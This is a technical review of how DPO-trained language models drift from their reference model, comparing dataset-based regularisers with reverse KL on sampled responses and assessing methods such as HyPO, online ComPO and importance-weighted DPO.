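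Training on the model's own samples makes squeezing less likely, since the model rarely samples a very improbable response, but it does not prevent displacement in general. The models that lost their refusals had generated both responses in every pair, and these pairs caused displacement because the two responses were too similar.

### Longer answers

A policy's responses can also drift from the dataset in length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets in which chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones. Chosen and rejected responses average 37.9 and 35.2 tokens in the Reddit summaries, and 79.6 and 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues. The 256 answers they sampled from each trained model were about twice as long as those in the data, and longer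 still at smaller β. For the summaries, twice the average length is well over two standard deviations above the mean.

Longer answers matter for drift because the reverse KL of a whole response is a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

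If the policy differs from the reference model by 0.1 nats at every position, a 38-token summary contributes 3.8 nats and a 76-token summary contributes 7.6. Half of the larger figure comes from positions that few responses in the dataset reach. Continuing past the usual end also adds to the difference. If the reference model would stop there with probability 0.9 and the policy with probability 0.1, that one decision adds 1.76 nats. A dataset estimate reflects the end-token decision only where the fixed responses end, and it doesn't include anything the policy writes after that point.

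In their work on scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues looked at the link on responses from the policy itself. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error}$$

where |*y*| is the length in tokens and γ is the drift per token. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and more when β held the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that models with limited capacity latch on to simple features such as length. However, since a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, a policy that drifted equally at every position would produce a good fit even if it had learned nothing about length.

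Park and colleagues also found that length accounts for only part of the drift. When they added a length penalty to the DPO loss, models trained at low β could write answers no longer than those of models trained at β = 0.5, but still had a significantly higher KL divergence. Across all their runs, length and KL were only weakly correlated, so answer length can't substitute for measuring KL.

### A format that breaks

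Drift off the dataset is hard to see in chat responses because they have no sharp boundary between normal and strange. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the boundary is clear. Its models turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two loudspeaker settings, and any output other than a pair of numbers in square brackets is invalid.

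They trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO and with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the current policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and a reward function scores them, here with −1 for anything malformed. The table gives the share of valid outputs on requests of a kind absent from training:

| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
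| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues explain the gap by noting that DPO changes the probability of every output outside the preference pair without supervision, while GRPO penalises a malformed output as soon as the policy generates one.

The first row can't support this for DPO because setting β to zero in the paper's loss makes the loss on every pair log 2 whatever the policy does, which leaves no gradient to train on. The 0% may just be the score of an untrained model. Training used a minimal prompt, but the untuned models were scored with a detailed one, so the table has no comparable starting rate. The low DPO scores could therefore mean that the models forgot the format or that they never learned it. The 1.5B model's drop from 69% to 10% as β rises from 0.5 to 1.0 also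 doesn't fit the simple explanation that β limits drift.

Another of their experiments gives cleaner evidence, because the starting rates are known. They took ten models already trained with GRPO and trained them further with DPO at β = 1.0. Seven kept their valid-output rate or improved it. The other three fell from 100% to 78%, from 100% to 74% and from 93% to 73%. DPO can therefore make a model less reliable at a format it had already learned, though it didn't in most of these runs. These rates measure validity rather than KL, so we can't use them to work out how far the models drifted in nats.

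### Falls that a good policy needs

Falling likelihoods are not always a problem. Rafailov and colleagues argue that they are necessary for improvement, because summary quality in their runs at first rose as the chosen log-ratio fell.

A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The reference model generates two responses independently, and a Bradley–Terry judge chooses between them. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective produces the best response more than 99.99% of the time. Under that policy, the average log-ratio is −6.2 for chosen responses and −11.6 for rejected ones. Both averages fall even though the policy is optimal. The chosen average falls because lower-reward responses win some comparisons, and the optimal policy gives those responses very little probability.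 The reverse KL is only 1.10 nats.

So the likelihood of chosen responses should fall when the policy can do better than the typical chosen response. But calling this drop necessary is too strong as a general claim. On the refusal task, training on clearly distinct pairs made the chosen responses more likely without reducing refusals, and Rafailov and colleagues had no runs that held the chosen likelihood fixed for comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the question more formally, using the distribution that generated the data to derive conditions under which a response becomes more or less likely.

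Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They suspect it is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. Refusal training is riskier because refusals similar to the chosen one and responses that comply with the request are both plausible answers to the same prompt.

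The size of the drift doesn't distinguish the two cases either. The lowercase "no" in OLMo-1B gained 0.90 in probability, so it must have started at 0.10 or less. The reverse KL for that token was therefore at least about 2.3 nats, though readers would barely notice the change. Llama's fall in refusals from 74.4% to 33.4% could occur with an average reverse KL as low as 0.37 nats at the temperature used for testing. The true figure was probably higher, but a KL limit of 0.5 nats would not have ruled out that loss. Detecting it required sampling from the trained model and having a judge read the samples.

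## Training runs that record both measures

The most direct test is to measure drift at the same checkpoints on both the responses in the dataset and new responses sampled from the policy. Few researchers have done this. The two main studies, both from 2024, are Tang and colleagues' work on generalised losses and Rafailov and colleagues' work on scaling laws.

### The offline regulariser traced against KL

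Tang and colleagues trained language models with about 700 million parameters, from Google's T5X family, on a public dataset of summaries with human preference labels. Each run started from the reference model and had a fixed β. The training program logged the offline regulariser, which is half the squared margin averaged over dataset pairs. A separate program estimated the reverse KL from samples of the policy, every 200 steps for the first 2,000 steps and every 2,000 steps after that. The team plotted the two quantities against each other on logarithmic scales.

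With IPO's squared loss and a large β, the regulariser stayed small and the two quantities rose together. With a small β, the regulariser grew quickly and its relation to the KL became hard to see. Tang and colleagues draw a box around the region where the two agree best:

| | Lower end | Upper end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, from generated responses | 0.32 | 32 | 100-fold |
| Offline regulariser, from dataset pairs | 0.032 | 3.2 | 100-fold |

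The regulariser and the KL both grow a hundredfold, and the KL is ten times higher at both ends of the range. The paper describes the variations in KL as "an order of magnitude more drastic" and warns that small changes in the regulariser can cause much bigger changes in the KL, but these ranges don't show that the KL varies more. If the two are roughly proportional, doubling the regulariser doubles the KL. The KL does rise by more in absolute terms, but that comparison depends on the unit, because the KL is in nats and the regulariser is in squared nats. In bits, the KL would be seven times higher instead of ten.

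The higher level matters for a different reason: a simple model predicts a lower one. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the log-ratios of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with variance *s*². The ratio π_θ/π_ref must average 1 over those responses, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. This forces the mean log-ratio to be −*s*²/2. Under the policy, the log-ratios have the same variance but a mean of +*s*²/2, and that mean is the reverse KL. For two independent responses from either model, half the squared margin then averages

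$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2} m^2\right] = s^2 = 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

So the regulariser should be twice the KL, but in these runs it was about a tenth of the KL. By this standard, the dataset pairs understated the drift by a factor of about 20. The normal distribution is only a rough assumption, but the pairs could plausibly understate the drift, because the margin cancels any change that the two responses share and the policy may have changed most on responses unlike those in the dataset.

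The box also ends at a low regulariser value, 3.2, which corresponds to a typical margin of 2.5. If every pair had that margin, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 would be 0.58, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. If the same limit applied to DPO runs at the usual β, many would pass it while the loss was still fairly high. However, the limit comes from one model size and one task, and Tang and colleagues show it only as a box on a plot, without a correlation coefficient.

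The relation breaks down at small β partly because the regulariser and the reverse KL have matching gradients only on pairs from the current policy, and a small β lets the policy move far from the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the directions of the two gradients at values of β from 0.05 to 1, using an example with four possible responses. The reference model gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The reference model also supplies the pairs for the regulariser. The directions agreed well at large β, but the agreement fell quickly at small β and could turn negative.

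We can calculate the values for a table of logits at the exact optimum. A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles:

| β | Reverse KL (nats) | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 2.30 | −0.05 |

By the time the policy has drifted about one nat, a small step that lowers the penalty hardly lowers the KL at all.

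### Other losses, and what β controls

Tang and colleagues repeated the trace for the six losses they had tried on the three-response bandit. The pattern was similar for all of them, though the KL varied slightly more with DPO's logistic loss. At small β, the median KL during training was much the same for all six losses. At large β, it was lowest for the squared and truncated squared losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. This fits the trace, since the choice of loss affected drift mainly in the range where the regulariser and the KL were related.

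In another experiment, a preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges, both to relabel the dataset and to evaluate the trained policies. As KL increased, performance rose and then fell, peaking at about the same KL for all six losses. The peak came at a β near 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses, but mostly nearer 10 for the others. In these runs, KL on generated responses was a better guide to the best checkpoint than β.

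The same plots show that β alone doesn't set the KL, since a policy trained at a fixed β could reach a range of KL values depending on how long it trained. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that DPO "solves for the exact policy given a specific KL divergence", which holds at most for the ideal solution.

### Two humps from the same runs

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 runs in total. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They evaluated the final model and four intermediate checkpoints from each run, using GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with those in the dataset. They plotted the win rate against the square root of the reverse KL, estimated from generated summaries. A second set of plots uses the square root of the negated chosen log-ratio,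 which they interpret as a forward KL.

Both sets of plots rise and then fall. The plots against reverse KL also show that the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones at the same settings and began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC for the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no deterioration.

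The shared hump doesn't mean that one measure can replace the other. During a run, both measures tend to grow while the win rate rises and falls. Anything that grows throughout a run, including the number of training steps, would produce a hump on such a plot.

The fitted curves don't settle the matter either. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a formula from earlier work on RLHF, which with *d* for the square root of the KL is

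$$W(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Suppose the other measure *f* were always half of *d*. Substituting *d* = 2*f* gives a curve of the same form, with different values of *a* and *b*. It would fit just as well and peak at the same height, but at half the distance. A good fit on both plots therefore doesn't rule out a constant-factor error of any size.

Each plot pools runs with different values of β, so if the pooled points lie close to one curve on both plots, the two measures must rank checkpoints in a broadly similar order. But the curve is nearly flat at the top. Its height stays within 5% of the maximum while *d* ranges from 0.7 to 1.33 times its value at the peak, a range over which the KL grows 3.6-fold. With a peak win rate of 60%, a 5% drop is 3 percentage points, which is about the standard error of a win rate near one half on the 256 prompts used in the evaluation. The win rates are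 therefore too noisy to show whether the two measures agree near the peak, where a developer would want to stop.

Another problem is that the square root is defined only when the average chosen log-ratio is zero or negative, so the plot could not show a checkpoint that had made the chosen responses more likely.

The chosen log-ratio may still be useful as a stopping signal. A developer could find the value at which quality peaks in one run and watch for it in later runs with the same model, data and loss. The developer wouldn't need to convert the log-ratio into nats of KL, but would need to generate responses from at least one run to measure win rates.

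A direct test would plot reverse KL against the chosen log-ratio, with one point per checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues had the data for this plot but published only plots of each measure against win rate. They ran each configuration once and reported no error bars. They also found that win rate rose and then fell as KL increased for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogues, but the comparison with the chosen log-ratio comes from Pythia models on one summarisation task.

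### The best checkpoint can come early

When β was small, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. The win rate then declined while the KL kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues saw this at all three model sizes.

A quarter of an epoch is only about 180 updates, since a full pass takes about 720 at the batch size of 128. The learning rate rose over the first 150 of those, so these runs had their best win rate within about 30 updates of reaching the full learning rate. There are too few checkpoints to say more precisely when the peak occurred.

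The KL rose almost continuously even though β stayed constant. A single KL measurement at the end of training would show how far the policy had drifted, but not that the policy had been better hundreds of updates earlier.

### Accuracy and loss are poor guides to quality

Rafailov and colleagues plotted accuracy and loss on the dataset against win rate. Developers get both measures without extra work, so they would be convenient for choosing the best checkpoint if they tracked win rate. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, the relation disappeared. The results for loss were similar.

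They suggest an explanation based on the token-by-token reading of DPO, in which each possible next token has a value *Q*. The value of a partial response is then

$$V = \beta \log \sum_{\text{tokens}} e^{Q/\beta}$$

The sum includes tokens that never follow that text in the dataset. As β gets smaller, *V* approaches the largest *Q* in the sum, so a single overvalued token can determine *V*. The model could then rank the dataset's pairs correctly and still write poor responses. This would also explain why small values of β harm the model most, but Rafailov and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

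### Policies that drift without learning the pairs

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a second study from Google DeepMind, also reports no link between accuracy and quality. It compares offline training on a fixed dataset with online training on the policy's own responses, using the IPO loss for both. The four datasets are Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

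In both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL on generated responses increased. At the same KL, online policies generally had the higher win rate. Offline policies learned to pick the preferred response in 60–70% of the fixed dataset's pairs, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, which is no better than guessing. The online policies must have moved considerably from their reference model to improve as much as they did, so accuracy near 50% doesn't show that a policy has stayed close to its reference model.

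The average log-ratio of the chosen responses fell in every kind of run, and most in the offline ones. Tang and colleagues show this against training steps rather than KL, so it isn't clear how much the log-ratios of an online and an offline policy differ at the same KL. Still, the online runs are another case of a policy improving while the chosen responses lose probability.

Even the online policies could not rank pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance. On those responses, the log-ratio measured how far the policy had moved but was useless as a reward.

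An experiment by Tang and colleagues bears on whether a better dataset could close the gap. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training, so the offline policy saw the same responses as the online one in a different order. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Slight shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did. This fits the gradient identity, which requires pairs from the policy as it is at each step, so a dataset with the right responses can still fall short if it presents them at the wrong time.

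These experiments used 770-million-parameter models. The gap between online and offline training shrank somewhat at 3 and 11 billion parameters but didn't close. This is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to very small models, though even 11 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Recent runs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but don't seem to have repeated the direct comparison. Several report only one measure, or report both but on different runs.

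In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a variant of DPO that adjusts β for each pair. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct for one epoch and measured forward KL and performance on a chat benchmark five times along the way. Both rose faster with larger adjustments to β. In a separate experiment, they compared KL with win rate across four values of β, but they used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a different dataset, so the two sets of results can't be paired.

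*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots what it calls the KL divergence of DPO and three variants, measured on held-out chosen responses. It interprets a higher value as a sign of more efficient training. But an average over chosen responses doesn't measure how far each policy drifted on its own responses.

The decline in quality recurs in newer models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on Reddit summaries for up to four epochs. By the second epoch, the model's win rate against the original model was well below 50%. The paper also tracks likelihood displacement during training.

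Nguyen and colleagues come closest to a new comparison. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on Reddit summaries for two epochs, with three random seeds per setting. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods tested reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data, then declined as the reverse KL rose. This resembles the early peak in the Pythia runs, and the repeated seeds make it less likely to be due to chance.

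They also recorded a dataset measure, the average of π_θ/π_ref rather than of its logarithm, and it fell as training went on. The expected value of this average over responses from the reference model is always 1, however far the policy has drifted. If the average over a finite sample falls well below 1, the sample is probably missing responses to which the policy has moved probability. For policy B in the four-response example, a sample without the rare response gives an average of about 0.2, because the policy puts 80% of its probability on that response.

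The preference data for the Llama models didn't come from their own reference model, so the average need not stay at 1 even in theory. Nguyen and colleagues don't plot the average against the KL, so their results show only that the two moved in opposite directions.

The fall in the ratio also explains how their method works. It multiplies the loss on each pair by an importance weight, the product of the two responses' probability ratios, with a cap. The weight shrinks as both responses become less likely. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give a weight of about 0.00002, so the pair has almost no further effect. At β = 0.01, training effectively stopped at a reverse KL of about 30 nats, without anyone choosing a stopping point. The method limits drift because the dataset no longer resembles what the policy writes, not because reweighting estimates the KL accurately.

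## What happens when fresh samples are added to DPO

If DPO policies drift because the loss contains log-ratios only for the dataset's responses, then penalising log-ratios on responses newly sampled from the policy should reduce the drift. Several methods are based on this idea, and their results can be used to test it. HyPO provides the cleanest test because it adds only the penalty and leaves the DPO loss and preference data unchanged.

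### HyPO

Song and colleagues would ideally cap the policy's reverse KL at the RLHF bound of 2*R′*/β. Since nobody knows the right *R′* for DPO, their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), uses a penalty of adjustable weight λ instead. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs from the dataset and compute the usual DPO loss.
2. Draw prompts from the same dataset and have the current policy write responses to them.
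3. Score each new response with the policy and the reference model to get its log-ratio.
4. Compute the KL term below from these scores.
5. Update the policy to lower the DPO loss plus λ times the KL term.

$$\text{KL term} = \sum_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot \mathrm{sg}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the log-ratio as a constant when computing gradients. In the notation used for the offline regulariser, each new response contributes ℓ(*y*)*s*(*y*), and the average of this over the policy's responses is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL. Differentiating the average of the log-ratios, though more obvious, fails because the gradient of each log-ratio is *s*(*y*), which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The penalty would then add noise without restraining the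 policy.

To reduce noise further, Song and colleagues generate two responses per prompt and subtract each one's log-ratio from the other's. The gradient for a prompt is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\ell_1 - \ell_2)\,s_1 + (\ell_2 - \ell_1)\,s_2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_1 - \ell_2)(s_1 - s_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

where *m* is the margin between the two new responses. This is half the gradient of the squared-margin penalty that the DPO loss already contains. With two responses per prompt, HyPO therefore takes DPO's own penalty and applies it to new pairs as well as old ones, which is very close to the experiment we would want.

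The new responses need no labels because a log-ratio doesn't depend on which response is better and can be computed from the two models without a judge or a reward model. This also limits HyPO, which penalises a good response and a bad one equally if their log-ratios are the same. HyPO still gets all its information about preferences from the dataset.

### HyPO's results

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries for one epoch, with β = 0.05 for both methods and λ = 0.0001 for HyPO. The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments on 600 posts.

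| Model | Method | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.90 ± 1.29 | 42.17% ± 2.5 | 0.16 ± 0.05 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.07 ± 2.34 | 46.44% ± 2.39 | 0.37 ± 0.05 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 68.95 ± 3.08 | 44.39% ± 0.4 | 2.43 ± 0.10 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 48.98 ± 4.23 | 50.50% ± 1.89 | 2.51 ± 0.13 |

The reverse KL fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, far more than it varied between seeds. The evidence that quality improved is weaker. The smaller model's win rate rose by 4.3 points, which is less than twice the standard deviation of either method. The larger model's 6.1-point gain in win rate is more convincing, but its reward score barely changed.

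These divergences are large for such short texts. Song and colleagues capped responses at 53 tokens, so the DPO figures come to at least 0.85 and 1.30 nats per token. At 1.30 nats, a typical token in the policy's summaries is nearly four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The cap also rules out very long answers as an explanation for the drift. HyPO still drifted by at least 0.51 and 0.92 nats per token, so the penalty reduced the drift but left most of it.

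On pairs from the current policy, while margins are small, DPO's built-in penalty gives the reverse KL a weight of β²/2, or 0.00125 here. HyPO's extra penalty has a weight of λ, which is about 8% of that, assuming the training code averages both terms the same way. If the built-in penalty had been at full strength, such a small addition should have made little difference.

That supports the idea that the built-in penalty had largely stopped restraining the policy. The penalty may have weakened because the dataset's responses no longer resembled the policy's own, or because the DPO loss flattened as the margins grew. HyPO's penalty avoids both problems because it uses new responses and its squared margin never flattens.

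Song and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs with each method, using three seeds, and measured reverse KL on 300 validation posts. HyPO stayed closer to the reference model as training continued. They plotted only the KL for these runs, so we don't know whether HyPO also prevented the loss of quality that other studies found in long DPO runs.

Their chat experiment fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback:

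| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.10 | 26.0% |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4% |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7% |

DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, while HyPO kept it almost unchanged. But in this experiment HyPO, unlike DPO, also penalised every generated token by a fixed amount. Song and colleagues report no KL values for the chat models, so readers can't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the length penalty.

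### Online ComPO

Chen and colleagues took up the same idea in September 2026 with an online version of ComPO. ComPO usually starts from a model already trained with DPO. It makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks each one against a few preference pairs. A change passes if it makes the chosen responses more likely on average and the rejected ones less likely. Combining the changes that pass with the reverse of those that fail gives a direction in which to move the model.

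Chen and colleagues analyse one of the two forms of the online version. In this form, the algorithm computes the next policy and accepts it only if its exact reverse KL is below a fixed limit, so every policy stays within the limit if the first one does. Chen and colleagues prove that each policy falls short of the best policy within the limit by at most a coverage constant times the square root of its error in ranking the reference model's responses. However, they don't prove that training makes this error small, and nobody can calculate the exact KL of a real language model.

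The form they actually ran instead generates responses from the current policy, divides each log-ratio by the response's length, and averages the results. Call this average *d*. It sets the size of the next step:

$$\text{step size} = \frac{\gamma}{1 + \rho\,\max(d - \tau, 0)}$$

Here γ is the normal step size, τ is a threshold, and ρ sets how sharply the step shrinks once *d* exceeds τ. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 10, *d* = 0.3 would cut the step to a third of γ. The dataset's pairs still determine the direction, and the step never reaches zero, so new samples can slow the drift but can't stop it or pull the policy back.

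Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this practical version. A per-token average is not the KL of whole responses, and smaller steps don't enforce a limit. They tested the version on three small models, each of which had already been through DPO:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, offline ComPO | AlpacaEval 2, smaller steps | Arena-Hard, offline ComPO | Arena-Hard, smaller steps |
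|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.20% | 17.43% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.35% | 12.70% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 40.00% | 42.07% | 57.7% | 63.3% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. Reusing batches that had earlier produced successful updates raised all six figures slightly further. Most of the gains are small, and the table gives single results with no measure of spread. In repeated runs of offline ComPO on a Mistral model, the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval figure was typically 0.8 to 1 point. Gemma's 5.6-point gain on Arena-Hard is the hardest to dismiss as noise.

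We can't tell from these results whether the drift fell, because Chen and colleagues report win rates but no KL values. They also don't compare their rule with a smaller fixed step, which might have produced the same gains without any generated responses.

### Importance weights instead of new samples

Generating responses is slow, so Nguyen and colleagues try to get the same effect from the existing pairs. They argue that DPO's built-in penalty approximates the KL only locally, while the policy is still close to the distribution that wrote the data. Suppose that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, and let *F* be the forward KL. The average gradient of the squared-margin penalty is then

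$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}m^2\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\ell(y)\,s(y)\big] + 2F\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[s(y)\big]$$

Nguyen and colleagues focus on the last term. Training moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the probability of both responses. The term also grows as the policy drifts. They conclude that the penalty itself pushes probability towards responses outside the data.

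That overstates the problem, because the other term counteracts it. If every response from the reference model has the same log-ratio, −*F*, the two terms cancel. In general, their sum is the gradient of the variance of the log-ratios over the reference model's responses. Variance doesn't change when all the values shift by the same amount, so the penalty allows a shared fall in probability but doesn't cause it. The conclusion that DPO's restraint is only local still holds.

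Their importance weights, built from the two responses' probability ratios, are meant to let an average over old pairs estimate an average over new ones. In the four-response example where the penalty's gradient stopped aligning with the KL gradient at small β, the weighted gradient stayed closely aligned with it throughout. But every response in that example had a probability of at least 0.1 under the reference model, so no single ratio could exceed 10.

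For real responses the weights can be very large, and the cap keeps a few pairs from dominating training. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would make the limit a minimum, but the text clearly describes a maximum.) The cap with the best win rate in the summarisation runs, about 92%, also gave the highest KL. Larger caps generally let the policy move further.

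The method doesn't always reduce drift. It halted the drift at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 its model drifted further than the other methods' models and still had a higher win rate. On Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.05, the judge preferred its model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones in 74.0% of comparisons, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

χPO, an existing method from Huang and colleagues included in the comparison, also avoided the decline in quality at β = 0.01. It too trains entirely on the fixed dataset, so a method can prevent that decline without new samples.

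### Penalties on the reference model's samples

A KL penalty takes less compute if it uses the forward KL, because one set of samples from the frozen reference model can be reused for the whole run. Song and colleagues mention several methods that do this. The gradient of the forward KL is the average of −*s*(*y*) over those samples, so the penalty is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's output.

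A forward KL penalty keeps the reference model's usual responses likely, but it barely depends on where any lost probability goes. Suppose the policy halves the probability of everything the reference model normally writes and gives the other half to one response that has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model. The forward KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the reverse KL is about 34 nats. If the response had probability 10⁻⁶⁰ instead, the reverse KL would rise to about 68 nats and the forward KL would stay at 0.69.

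The reverse KL has the opposite weakness. If a policy drops responses that hold half of the reference model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, while its forward KL is unbounded. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, tracks both divergences, arguing that a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of "shortcut" responses with little reverse-KL penalty if the reference model also gives those responses. HyPO's penalty would therefore do little to stop a policy from losing variety.

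Some methods add a supervised term on the dataset's chosen responses, which approximates a forward-KL penalty only if those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such method on summarisation, and at β = 0.01 the model still drifted too far and lost quality, much as it did with plain DPO.

Results on mathematics are mixed. Oh and colleagues compared DPO with RPO, which adds a supervised term on correct solutions, and DPOP, which penalises falls in their probability. Average accuracy over seven sets of benchmarks was:

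| Model | DPO | RPO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.9% | 45.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.6% | 45.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 29.5% | 25.0% |

Keeping the probability of good responses high did not reliably produce a better model. These results measure accuracy, so they can't show which method caused the least drift.

Another type of penalty compares the models' hidden states. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to distinguish the policy's hidden states from the reference model's, and penalises the policy when the two are easy to tell apart. The states are computed on the dataset's chosen and rejected responses, so any benefit would not be evidence about whether new samples help.

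### New pairs with labels

Online DPO goes further than HyPO by having a judge label new pairs from the current policy throughout training. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, so each batch of pairs represents the policy at the start of its round but becomes less representative as the policy changes.

Adding fresh samples to DPO changes two things. DPO's built-in penalty now applies to the policy's own responses, where its gradient matches that of the reverse KL. A judge also sees the responses that are gaining probability and can reject the bad ones. A better result from online DPO could come from either change.

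The judge seems to matter. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the online policies performed better than the offline ones at the same amount of drift, but their performance still declined once they had drifted far enough. Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rates are below published results for PPO, which rewards good new responses as well as penalising drift. They suggest that PPO's separate reward model may generalise better.

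The effect also depends on which responses are new. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which the chosen responses are fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy, and shows that DPO then essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Early in training, the reason is that all pairs have about the same weight in the gradient, so the rejected responses contribute an average of *s*(*y*) over the policy's own samples, which is zero. The remaining gradient pushes the policy towards the chosen responses, whoever wrote them, and this can move it away from the reference model.

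Pan and colleagues also cite reports that relying too heavily on the policy's own responses can make training unstable and sharply reduce performance. They recommend studying how to mix new data with old rather than assuming more new data is always better.

### Would a larger β have worked as well?

To credit new samples with an improvement, a comparison should change nothing else. These are the main comparisons by that standard:

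| Comparison | Same β | Same preference pairs | Same computation | KL reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO and DPO, summaries | yes | yes | no: 4–5 hours against 1–2 | yes |
| HyPO and DPO, chat | yes | yes | no: 18 hours against 3 | no |
| Online and offline ComPO | β not used at this stage | yes | no: extra generation | no |
| Importance-weighted DPO and DPO | yes | yes | nearly | yes |

HyPO's summarisation runs are the best evidence that a reverse-KL penalty on fresh samples reduces drift. HyPO ran longer than DPO, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the extra time went to generating and scoring responses, which added no information about preferences. The win rate did not fall, which is more interesting than the drop in reverse KL, since the penalty targets reverse KL directly.

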